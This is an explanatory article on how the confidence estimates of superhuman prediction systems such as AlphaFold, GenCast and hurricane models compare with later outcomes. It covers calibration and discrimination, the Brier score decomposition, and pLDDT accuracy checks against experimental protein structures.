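# Superhuman prediction systems and how their confidence estimates held up against outcomes

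## What the systems predict and how a confidence estimate is checked

A superhuman prediction system is a computer program that predicts a type of outcome more accurately than the best human experts or the best method those experts had built before it. Such programs exist for protein shapes, weather and board games such as chess. Many of them give each prediction a confidence estimate, which is a number or range that expresses how accurate or how likely the prediction is. Users rely heavily on this estimate because their own knowledge doesn't help them much in judging which predictions are good. In all three fields, the correct answer usually becomes known later, so people can compare the confidence estimate with what happened.

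### What goes in and what comes out

A protein is a chain of amino acids (biochemists call each link a residue) that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Finding this shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind, predicts the shape from the protein's sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that takes this sequence and the aligned sequences of related proteins, and returns coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen. It also predicts how accurate the result is at each residue, as a pLDDT score from 0 to 100. Researchers can check the predicted shape and its scores once a laboratory has determined the structure by experiment.

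*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) presents a weather model of the same name that takes the current state of the global atmosphere and the state twelve hours earlier, and produces a possible state for twelve hours later. The model then uses its own output as input for the next step, and thirty steps make a fifteen-day forecast. Each run begins from fresh random noise, so fifty runs give fifty different forecasts. Meteorologists call such a set an ensemble, and a narrower spread means higher confidence. In forecasts starting a week before Typhoon Hagibis hit Japan in October 2019, the predicted storm tracks varied widely, but in those starting a day before landfall they were close together. To check the forecasts, researchers compare them with a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model.

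A chess engine evaluates a position in pawns or as chances of winning, drawing and losing. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, can give a single number between −1 (a loss for the player to move) and 1 (a win). In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) interpret that number as the expected result when both sides play optimally. Researchers can later check the evaluation against the result of an actual game from the position or, if the position is simple enough for a computer to work through every continuation, against the result of perfect play.

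### Whom each system surpasses

For AlphaFold, "superhuman" means better than scientists using the best tools they had, because no biochemist predicts a protein's shape to atomic precision by eye. AlphaFold competed against other methods in 2020 at CASP14, a round of a biennial contest in protein structure prediction. Its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*, a virology paper, reports that the methods AlphaFold beat included human-assisted approaches as well as pure programs.

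Weather predictions can be compared with two benchmarks, and the results differ between them. The first is physics-based forecasting, in which a computer approximately solves the equations of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs the leading ensemble of this kind, ENS. Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ENS over 2019 on 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time, and GenCast's forecasts were significantly better on 97.4% of them. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes GenCast as the first machine-learning ensemble to beat ENS significantly at high resolution.

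The systems can also be compared with human forecasters, most clearly on hurricanes. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of each storm's position and wind speed every six hours and checks its accuracy after the season. For 2025, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the average of a Google DeepMind ensemble slightly beat the official Atlantic track forecasts at 12 to 72 hours ahead. It also beat the official eastern Pacific track forecasts at 48 to 120 hours. For storm intensity in the Atlantic, the official forecast beat every model at 12 and 96 hours and was about level with DeepMind's at the other lead times. Preliminary figures for 2026, up to 6 September, show that the DeepMind model's track forecasts were more accurate than the official forecast and all other public guidance, according to Local 10's *The AI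 hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

The human forecasters in these comparisons had help from AI models and may have read the output of the model they were compared with. The hurricane center began using AI models in late June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its blended guidance in 2026, as its operations chief told AFP in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. The graders also have ties to the developer. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) lists Cangialosi and Martinez as co-authors of its cyclone paper, along with James Franklin, the retired branch chief who supplied the 2026 figures. These ties are less worrying than they sound, since a track error is just the distance between two points on a map.

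Whether a system counts as superhuman also depends heavily on the quantity it predicts. In 2025 the European Centre's own AI model had lower track errors than the official hurricane forecast, but for intensity it showed basically no skill, in the words of Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's error falls below that of a crude baseline, which uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour. A forecast with zero skill is no better than the baseline. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models persistently underestimate storm strength.

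Chess has the simplest comparator, the human champion, but even there the use of "superhuman" varies. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for grading AI systems by level, reserves the term for systems that outperform 100% of humans. It puts AlphaFold and the game engines AlphaZero and Stockfish at that level, and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, one level lower, though it calls these placements approximate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts Deep Blue's victory as an early case of superhuman performance. One match against one champion is consistent with either classification, and the choice doesn't affect conclusions about present-day engines.

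### Calibration and discrimination

A program can predict more accurately than every expert and still give confidence estimates that are too high, so the estimates are checked separately for calibration and discrimination. Estimates are well calibrated if they match observed results, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. They discriminate well if they separate better predictions from worse ones, or likely events from unlikely ones, whatever numerical scale they use.

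Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no events, such as rain on 1,000 days, and 700 of them happen. Suppose also that a good observer could sort them beforehand into two halves. In one half 450 of the 500 events happen (90%), and in the other 250 do (50%). Three forecasters give their chances:

- Forecaster A says 70% every time.
- Forecaster B says 90% on the first half and 50% on the second.
- Forecaster C says 99% on the first half and 60% on the second.

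A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Its forecast never changes, so nobody can use it to choose a drier day. B is equally well calibrated and also distinguishes the two halves. C distinguishes them as well as B does but overestimates the chance of rain in both.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. When A forecasts a 70% chance of rain, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Since it rains on 70% of days, A's score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. B scores 0.17 and C about 0.179. C does slightly worse than B on both halves, with an average penalty of about 0.098 against B's 0.09 on the first and 0.26 against 0.25 on the second.

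Nobody can improve an expected Brier score by shading the truth. If a forecaster believes the chance is $p$ but reports $r$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $r=p$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation for forecasts that take a limited number of values. Let $p_k$ be one of the stated probabilities, $w_k$ the share of forecasts that use it, $q_k$ the frequency with which those events happened, and $\bar y$ the frequency over all events. The algebra above, applied within each group of forecasts, gives an average penalty of $(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k)$. Averaging over the groups and rearranging the second term yields

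$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}.$$

Base uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster. It equals the score of a forecaster who, like A, always states the overall frequency. Resolution measures how far the observed frequency in each group lies from the overall frequency, and higher resolution lowers the score. Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the observed frequencies. The literature usually calls this term "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad.

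| Forecaster | Base uncertainty | Resolution (subtract) | Miscalibration (add) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B: 90% and 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 |
| C: 99% and 60% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.179 |

C beats A even though all of A's percentages are right and all of C's are wrong. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states the general rule that a useful forecast has more resolution than miscalibration. Miscalibration is also easier to fix than poor resolution. Anyone with a record of C's past forecasts can recalibrate C by writing 90% wherever C says 99% and 50% wherever C says 60%, which makes C's forecasts match B's. Recalibration can't help A, who needs better information about the events.

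A resolution figure on its own does not establish that higher confidence goes with better predictions, because the formula measures only how much the frequencies differ between the groups. A forecaster D who sorts the events as B does but swaps the labels, giving 50% to the wetter half and 90% to the drier one, has the same resolution as B, 0.04. The swap gives D a miscalibration of 0.16 and a Brier score of 0.33, far worse than A's. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is always exactly wrong and has the highest resolution possible.

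*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score, not just squared error, splits in the same way. This analysis requires the confidence to be a probability, which not all of these systems supply. AlphaFold predicts each residue's accuracy score, so it is calibrated when the predicted score matches the actual one. For a weather ensemble, Price and colleagues require the spread to be as large, on average, as the forecast's errors. Discrimination applies more easily to these systems because it only requires that predictions can be ranked by confidence.

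Checking a probability also takes many cases. Rain on a day with a 30% chance of rain doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 70% chance, the number that happen will typically fall between 61 and 79, varying by chance. Forecasts for neighbouring weather stations or successive positions in one chess game are far from independent, so in practice the range is wider than it would be for the same number of independent forecasts.

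### What an average can hide

A is perfectly calibrated overall only because two large errors cancel. Its forecasts are 20 points too low on the first half of the days and 20 points too high on the second half. A farmer whose fields mostly get the second kind of day would hear "70%" all season and see rain half the time. Calibration over a set of cases doesn't guarantee calibration over a smaller set within it, so B could have the same problem within smaller groups of days.

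The hurricane center's own forecasters assign each area of disturbed weather a chance of becoming a tropical cyclone, in steps of ten percentage points. In 2025 they made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic. Cangialosi and colleagues call the 48-hour forecasts generally well calibrated, but storms formed somewhat more often than stated when the forecasters gave chances of 70 to 90%. The same happened in the seven-day forecasts at 10 to 30%. These errors are visible because the center sorts its forecasts by stated probability, as the Brier split does. An error that depends on something else, such as the region of ocean or the type of storm, is visible only when someone sorts the forecasts by that factor.

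### Why the outcome has to be unknown

C's forecasts also show why checking a system on old cases proves little. Someone who already has the 1,000 outcomes can relabel C's numbers to fit them exactly, and the new forecasts will look perfectly calibrated on those 1,000 days however well they do on the next 1,000. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers can even memorize the outcomes, and its confidence on those cases then reflects memory. A confidence estimate can be tested only on outcomes that influenced neither the system nor the people tuning it.

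The three fields test their systems on unseen outcomes in different ways. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that CASP's organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are still solving or have just solved but not released, and that teams typically have three weeks to send in predictions. After the contest, Jumper and colleagues ran a larger check on structures newer than any in AlphaFold's training set. GenCast's developers trained it on the weather of 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. That keeps the answers out of the training data, but the 2019 weather was public long before the paper appeared, so readers have to trust that nobody used it to choose between versions of the model. Forecasts issued in real time, like the hurricane center's, avoid this problem. The center also keeps its original forecast in the record when a special advisory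 replaces it.

The outcomes used to check forecasts are themselves partly estimates. Hurricane forecasts are checked against a "best track", a smoothed history of the storm that analysts draw up afterwards, which can differ by five to ten miles from the position of a well-observed eye at a given hour. The GenCast comparison checked GenCast against the reanalysis it was trained on and ENS against the European Centre's operational starting conditions. Small gaps between confidence and outcome can come from the reference data as easily as from the forecast.

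### Questions with and without an outcome

Whether anyone can build such a record depends on the question. Experts can judge some answers on the spot. If a chess engine reports a mate in two, a club player can check it by working through the replies, so the engine's confidence adds little.

For other questions, experts cannot judge the answer, but it can later be checked against an outcome. Fluri and colleagues (2023) described a program that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. No one could grade that number at the time, but after the final it could be added to a record of forecasts with known results. Predictions of protein structures and weather are of this kind, as are game evaluations. Fluri and colleagues point out that people can easily see whether a chess program won but cannot reliably judge its individual moves.

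Some questions will never have an outcome to check a prediction against, so they cannot produce a record like A's or B's. Fluri and colleagues give the example of bail. A program may predict that a suspect will commit another crime if released, but if the judge jails the suspect, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. For some of these questions, people would disagree about the right decision even if they had all the facts, for instance because they disagree about what is fair.

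Within these fields, some predictions are checked late and others cannot be checked at all. When DeepMind predicted structures for nearly all human proteins in 2021, only 35% of those proteins had any entry in the public archive of experimental structures, and many entries covered just a fragment, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. Some proteins are hard to study experimentally because they sit in membranes or have no fixed shape. The proteins that laboratories can check are therefore not a random sample, and calibration on them may not hold for the rest. The problem is greater in chess, where nobody knows the result of perfect play from an ordinary middlegame position, and the only outcome available is the result of one game between two particular players.

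## AlphaFold's predicted error and the structures solved afterwards

AlphaFold's confidence estimate, pLDDT, is a prediction of another score, the local distance difference test (lDDT). Once the experimental structure is known, researchers can calculate the actual lDDT and compare it with the prediction residue by residue.

### How lDDT scores a residue

Most measures of accuracy start by laying the predicted structure over the experimental one. lDDT avoids this step by comparing distances within each structure. AlphaFold predicts a version that uses one atom per residue, the alpha carbon, which is the backbone atom that carries the side chain. The calculation for a single residue goes as follows:

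1. In the experimental structure, find every other alpha carbon within 15 ångström (Å) and measure how far away it is.
2. Measure the same distances in the prediction.
3. Work out what share of the distances differ by less than 0.5 Å, then by less than 1, 2 and 4 Å.
4. Average the four shares and put the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose a residue has five neighbours (a real one in a compact protein has dozens):

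| Neighbour | Distance in experiment (Å) | Distance in prediction (Å) | Difference (Å) | Tolerances met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.5, 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 2, 4 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 13.2 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 6.0 | none |

Of the five distances, one is right to within 0.5 Å (20%), two to within 1 Å (40%), three to within 2 Å (60%) and four to within 4 Å (80%). The residue's lDDT is the average of these percentages, 50. A residue would score 90 if 70% of its distances were right to within 0.5 Å, 90% to within 1 Å and all to within 2 Å.

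A neighbour that is 60 Å out of place lowers a residue's score no more than one that is 6 Å out of place. Atoms more than 15 Å away don't count, so a residue can score 100 even when AlphaFold has put its whole neighbourhood in the wrong place relative to the rest of the protein.

### How the network learns to predict it

AlphaFold calculates pLDDT in a separate output branch at the end of the network, which *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) calls a dedicated confidence head. Jumper and colleagues describe this branch as a small network that processes each residue's final internal values, at the same stage where AlphaFold predicts side-chain angles.

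During training the experimental structure is available, so the software can calculate the true lDDT of each structure the network predicts. The confidence head predicts this number by assigning a probability to each of 50 two-point bins that cover the scale. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct bin. Like the Brier score, this penalty is strictly proper.

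The published pLDDT is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the probability the head assigns to each bin. If the head assigns 60% to the bin centred at 95 and 40% to the bin centred at 65, the pLDDT is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 65 = 83. A user who sees only the 83 cannot tell whether the probability was split this way or was all close to 83.

A proper penalty encourages calibration on the training proteins. Testing whether that calibration carries over to other proteins requires structures that the network has never seen.

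### Checks on later structures

At CASP14, AlphaFold had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16 Å) on 87 domains, which are parts of proteins that fold as units. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 Å (2.7 to 4.0 Å). The intervals are so far apart that a lucky choice of proteins is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Jumper and colleagues superimposed each prediction on the experimental structure and took the root-mean-square distance between matching alpha carbons, over the best-fitting 95% of residues. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 Å for AlphaFold and 3.5 Å for the next best entry.

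This blind test established AlphaFold's accuracy, but 87 domains are too few to check a confidence scale that runs from 0 to 100, especially when most of the predictions were good. The developers' larger check, on newer structures that laboratories had deposited in the public archive (the Protein Data Bank), serves that purpose better. Jumper and colleagues averaged pLDDT and lDDT over each of 10,795 protein chains and fitted a straight line:

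$$\text{lDDT}=0.997\times\text{pLDDT}-1.17\qquad(r=0.76).$$

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* repeats the check for single residues. It uses 2,756,569 residues from 10,215 recent chains whose experimental resolution was better than 3.5 Å, and finds

$$\text{lDDT}=0.967\times\text{pLDDT}+1.9\qquad(r=0.73).$$

Both lines come very close to the slope of 1 and constant of 0 that perfect calibration would give. At a pLDDT of 70, the first line gives an average lDDT of 68.6 and the second gives 69.6. At 90, they give 88.6 and 88.9. AlphaFold was therefore overconfident by about one point on average, which hardly matters for any use of the predictions.

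This result is strong but has limits. Residues in one chain tend to be right or wrong together, so the number of independent cases is closer to 10,000 than to 2.8 million. A straight-line fit can also lie close to the diagonal even when the data fall above or below it over part of the scale. Finally, the network had not seen the test chains in training, but it had probably seen close relatives of many of them. When Jumper and colleagues measured backbone error on recent structures, they excluded every protein with a close relative in the training set, which left 3,144 chains. The confidence fits use more than three times as many.

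### Why a slope near 1 allows large errors

Calibration describes averages, and a correlation of 0.73 still allows large errors in individual cases. For example, AlphaFold might give two residues a pLDDT of 80 when their true scores are 70 and 90, and two others a pLDDT of 60 when their true scores are 50 and 70. The average would be right for each pair, so the fitted line would have a slope of 1 and a constant of 0, but every estimate would be wrong by 10 points. The correlation in this example would be 0.71, slightly below the one in the real data.

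The correlation also shows how much a user gains from looking at pLDDT. Without it, the best guess for every residue is the overall average, and the typical error is the standard deviation of the true scores. With it, the typical error shrinks by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

which is 0.65 for chains and 0.68 for residues. Reading the pLDDT therefore removes about a third of the uncertainty. The correlation also depends on the test set, because a set with more bad predictions in it gives any useful confidence estimate more to separate.

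AlphaFold's predicted lDDT is very helpful for choosing which of a thousand predictions to work on. It is much less helpful to someone who needs the position of one particular atom and might prefer to know the likely error in ångströms, which an lDDT does not give.

### Errors in ångström

Users commonly sort residues by two pLDDT cut-offs. The human proteome paper takes a score above 70 to mean that the backbone is generally correct. Its second cut-off is 90, above which about 80% of side chains were also rotated correctly at their first bond. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the atoms in these bands were from their experimental positions.

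The usual comparison between predicted and experimental structures has a weakness. In X-ray crystallography, the experiment yields a map of electron density, and a crystallographer builds a model of the atoms to fit it. The archive's "experimental structure" is that model. Some researchers had argued that where a prediction and a deposited model disagree, the prediction may be better, since loops and side chains are sometimes blurred in the map. The dispute can be settled only by comparing both with the map.

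Terwilliger and colleagues therefore made maps without using the deposited models. They took 215 crystal structures released between December 2021 and May 2022, after AlphaFold's publication, and recalculated each map from the raw X-ray data. They started from an AlphaFold prediction, and software then alternated between rebuilding the model against the data and running AlphaFold again. For most comparisons they used only the 102 structures with a free R value of 0.30 or lower. Free R measures how badly a model fits a portion of the X-ray data not used in fitting, like the error on a held-out test set in machine learning.

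The deposited models fitted these maps much better than AlphaFold's original predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56. Any bias left in the maps would have favoured AlphaFold, because its predictions were used to make them. So when a prediction disagrees with the deposited model of a well-resolved crystal, the prediction is usually wrong.

After establishing that the deposited models were a fair reference, they superimposed each prediction on its deposited model and measured the error of every alpha carbon. To see how much of the error might come from proteins' natural flexibility, they also compared 926 pairs of high-resolution structures, each pair of the same protein crystallised in two different packings.

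| pLDDT | Share of residues | Median error (Å) | Error above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | – | 0.3 | 5% |

The error rises steadily as confidence falls, so pLDDT discriminates well on this measure too. But even in the top band, above 90, the median error is twice the difference between two crystals of the same protein, and errors above 2 Å are twice as common as differences that large between crystals. The top band holds 86% of the residues, and 10% of those have errors above 2 Å, so discarding everything below 90 would still leave about two thirds of the errors that large.

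Terwilliger and colleagues also found that the errors have far longer tails than random scatter would produce. The median error of 0.6 Å is therefore a poor guide to the worst cases, and they recommend reading it alongside the share of very large errors. An error of about 1 Å makes little difference when comparing distantly related proteins, which often differ by 2 to 3 Å anyway, but it can spoil an attempt to work out how a drug molecule fits into a pocket.

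For a more local test, Terwilliger and colleagues compared how well the predicted and deposited side chains fit the density. They attached each predicted side chain to the deposited model's backbone so that backbone errors would not affect the comparison. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70 and away from contacts between neighbouring molecules in the crystal, 20% of the predicted side chains differed from the deposited ones by at least 1.5 Å. About a third of these, or 7% of the total, were clearly incompatible with the density. The true error rate is probably between 7% and 20%, because a wrong side chain can still be compatible with a blurred map. Between pairs of crystal forms, 6% of side chains differed by at least 1.5 Å and 2% were clearly incompatible with the density.

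AlphaFold did no better on the residues that biologists care about most. The publications on these structures mention 733 residues by name, usually because they do something important, and 53 of them (again 7%) had side chains incompatible with the data. Terwilliger and colleagues consider their side-chain results consistent with the error rates that DeepMind estimated during development. A "very high confidence" score does not mean that every detail of the prediction is right.

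### How much of the 10% is domain displacement?

The errors in the table are measured after superimposing whole structures, whereas pLDDT predicts how accurately each residue is positioned relative to its neighbours. Suppose a protein has two rigid domains, each 40 Å long, joined by a hinge. If AlphaFold predicted the inside of both domains perfectly but got the angle of the hinge wrong by 10 degrees, superimposing one domain would leave the far end of the other about 7 Å from its true position. Many residues would then have large errors, even though nearly all of them would have an lDDT close to 100 and a high pLDDT would be correct for them.

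Terwilliger and colleagues have evidence that such large-scale shifts are common. They applied a correction called morphing, which bends the prediction smoothly towards the deposited model. It moves each point by a weighted average of the shifts that would bring the surrounding alpha carbons into line with that model, mostly those within about 15 Å. This removes displaced domains and gradual distortions but leaves local mistakes in place. Over all 215 structures, morphing cut the median backbone error per structure from 1.0 to 0.4 Å. It cut the difference between pairs of crystal forms from 0.6 to 0.4 Å, so a typical morphed prediction is as close to the experiment as a second crystal form would be after the same correction.

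Distances within the structures show the same pattern. For alpha carbons 4 to 8 Å apart, predicted distances typically differed from experimental ones by about 0.1 Å, no more than the difference between two crystal forms. For atoms around 50 Å apart, the difference grew to 0.7 Å, compared with 0.4 Å between crystal forms.

A good part of the 10% therefore probably lies outside what pLDDT is meant to predict, but not all of it can. We can infer little about the tail from the typical structure, and morphing also reduced the differences between crystal forms, so the 5% baseline includes the same kind of movement. Some confident local predictions are plainly wrong. In archive entry 7s5L, AlphaFold gave six consecutive residues a pLDDT above 90, but their backbone misses the density altogether. Even in the side-chain test, which by design removes the effect of displaced domains, incompatible side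 chains were more than three times as common as in the crystal pairs.

None of this contradicts the calibration fits. A residue with a pLDDT of 92 has an expected lDDT of about 91, but that is an average over many residues, and some can score far lower. The table gives errors in ångström rather than lDDT, so it is more useful than the fits for anyone who needs absolute positions.

### Does the choice of structures matter?

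Terwilliger and colleagues chose difficult cases. X-ray detectors record the intensity of diffracted waves but not their phase, which crystallographers need to calculate the electron density map. The easy way to recover the phases is to borrow them from a similar known structure. The laboratories that solved these 215 structures had all recovered the phases by experiment instead. Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024), in *AlphaFold two years on*, infer that the easy way had probably failed, which suggests that many of these proteins had no close relative in the archive. Such proteins should also be hard for AlphaFold to predict.

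However, the sample seems to have been easier for AlphaFold than DeepMind's own large set of recent structures. The average pLDDT in the analysis was 94, and the median backbone error was 1.0 Å, less than half the 2.3 Å that DeepMind had found on its set. The requirement for a good map may be part of the reason. Each map started from an AlphaFold prediction, so proteins that AlphaFold predicted badly were less likely to yield a good map and end up among the 102. These data don't show whether this filter made the sample easier by more than the original choice of structures had made it harder within a given pLDDT band.

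The sample also includes few low-confidence residues. Only 4% had a pLDDT below 80, and Terwilliger and colleagues warn that the error figures there are uncertain. The 10% figure for the top band is based on far more data than the 77% figure for the bottom one. In AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins, 42% of residues fall below 70, many of them in regions that have no fixed shape to predict.

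### When the experimental structure is wrong

The deposited models of these crystals were mostly right, but some others in the archive are not. A common mistake is a register error, in which the model builder traces the chain correctly but assigns the amino acids one or more places too early or too late. The review *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* reports that researchers now find such errors by comparing deposited models with predictions. In these cases the prediction often fits the experimental data better than the human-built model. Kovalevskiy and colleagues mention an example from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules. The deposited structure appears to have its sequence shifted, whereas a model rebuilt with AlphaFold's help agrees well with the map.

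Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report further cases from CASP16, the 2024 round of the contest. The assessor for cryo-electron microscopy compared how well the experimental and predicted models fitted the maps, and could then suggest possible improvements to the experimental structures of three targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe the errors that predictions have helped correct in recent rounds as minor. They also think predictions of single proteins have stopped improving because, for most proteins, the predictions already match the experimental structures as closely as experimental uncertainty allows.

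*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that predictions agreed less well with experimental structures that had lower resolution or broke more of the known rules of protein geometry. Errors in the experimental structures would produce this pattern, but so would large, flexible proteins that are hard both to image and to predict, so the correlation doesn't show whether the experimental structures or the predictions are wrong.

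For a protein from a turkey virus, most groups predicted a neat helix where a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) experiment had shown a flexible loop. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the helix might be a real alternative shape, because NMR is done on proteins in solution, where they move more freely. They say this needs further experiments. They also report that current methods generally tend to predict tidy helices where the real protein is irregular, which is a reason to doubt their suggestion.

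A comparison by Fowler and Williamson, cited by Kovalevskiy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives better evidence on NMR structures as a group. It tested how well AlphaFold's model and the deposited structure fitted the NMR data for each of 904 human proteins. AlphaFold's model was significantly better for 30% of the proteins, and the deposited structure was significantly better for 2%.

An error in the reference structure makes AlphaFold look overconfident, because a correct prediction with a high pLDDT then receives a low lDDT. Some of the scatter in the 2021 fits must come from such errors, although nobody has measured how much. Newer structures can instead make the confidence estimate look better than it is, because laboratories now routinely start from an AlphaFold prediction when they build a model. Kovalevskiy and colleagues counted about 850 archive entries up to January 2023 whose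 papers used AlphaFold. If a builder leaves a mistaken loop in place because the map is too blurred to reveal the mistake, the prediction and its reference share the same error, and comparing them won't detect it. The 2021 checks largely avoid this problem, since they used structures from before AlphaFold was publicly available. Later checks need the kind of density maps that Terwilliger and colleagues used, or other evidence that AlphaFold has not influenced.

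### Self-estimates in CASP16

Since its 2022 round, CASP has required each group to submit its own pLDDT values with its predictions, and the assessors score how closely these match the true lDDT. On this score, Yuan and colleagues gave first place in CASP16 to the public server for AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024. The groups just behind it relied on the same server. The ranking doesn't measure how large the errors in AlphaFold 3's confidence estimates were.

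A second test measured how well confidence picks out the best of many predictions for the same protein, which depends only on discrimination. The organisers supplied about 8,000 structures for most targets, all generated with variants of AlphaFold 2, the 2020 model behind the calibration results above. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) describes this as a new part of the accuracy contest, alongside tasks on whole structures and on the contact surfaces between chains. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report the results for 24 single-protein targets whose structures differed widely in quality. Choosing by AlphaFold 2's own estimate typically gave a structure with an lDDT about 2 points below that of the best one available. The best methods that judged the structures independently of AlphaFold's estimate chose ones about 5 points below the best.

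The confidence head has an advantage over outside methods because it can use the network's internal values as well as the finished structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that outside methods had already found it hard to beat such built-in estimates in earlier rounds.

Choosing the best of several good predictions is harder. Each group could submit up to five structures per target and had to name the one it trusted most. A random choice among five would pick the best one 20% of the time, and Yuan and colleagues found that many of the leading groups did only slightly better. The most successful group picked its best structure for 30 of 74 targets. A group's five entries are often nearly identical, so a wrong choice may make little difference. Still, these results mean that small differences in confidence between two good predictions deserve little weight.

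### The predictions that people download

Most users of predicted structures don't see AlphaFold 3's better estimates of its own error. Most biologists consult the public AlphaFold Database, which holds more than 200 million structures. Sarti and Cazals described these in July 2026 as the output of AlphaFold 2, so the 2021 calibration fits and the error table of Terwilliger and colleagues still apply to the confidence scores shown there.

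Comparisons with solved structures are a less certain guide to proteins unlike those that laboratories have solved. Sarti and Cazals looked for errors in the AlphaFold database that can be detected without an experiment because the predicted shape is physically implausible. They repeatedly found helices of 100 to 300 residues, often with sharp bends, and long coils of stacked strands called beta solenoids. AlphaFold often gives such shapes a pLDDT above 70. A search for badly bent helices and twisted strands in the predictions for human proteins found 20,066 affected residues, about 0.2% of the total. That count covers only two recognisable types of error, and some of those residues may have had a low pLDDT as a warning. The search could not detect wrong structures that look normal, which only a comparison with an experiment would expose.

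## What a protein confidence score does and does not refer to

The calibration fits for pLDDT compare it with lDDT, the quantity that the confidence head learned to predict. Users often want to know something else, such as whether a protein has a fixed shape, what shape it takes in a living cell, or whether two proteins bind as AlphaFold predicts. A confidence score can be well calibrated for lDDT and still mislead someone who reads it as an answer to one of these questions.

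### Low pLDDT and proteins without a fixed shape

Some stretches of protein, called intrinsically disordered regions, never settle into one shape. By one estimate, they make up 37 to 50% of the residues in human proteins. Experiments can't give these residues fixed positions, so they have no true lDDT and the calibration fits exclude them.

AlphaFold returns coordinates and a pLDDT for every residue, including disordered ones, most of which get low scores. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* tests how well pLDDT alone identifies disordered residues on CAID, a benchmark for programs that predict disorder, and reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.897 on 178,124 residues. AUC measures discrimination, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen disordered residue has a lower pLDDT than a randomly chosen ordered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect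 separation. This result made pLDDT competitive with the best specialised program. A separate output of the network, trained to predict whether an experiment would resolve a residue, did slightly better at 0.921. Piovesan, Monzon and Tosatto (2022) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Intrinsic protein disorder and conditional folding in AlphaFoldDB*.

A low pLDDT can also mean that a residue has a fixed shape and AlphaFold failed to predict it. In archive entry 7KPX, AlphaFold predicted the compact part of one chain well. A long stretch of the same chain, which lies against other proteins in the complex, got a low pLDDT and was mostly wrong. AlphaFold was given only that chain, and the shape of the stretch depends on its partners. The human proteome paper reports lower accuracy in general for chains that make a large share of their contacts with different proteins.

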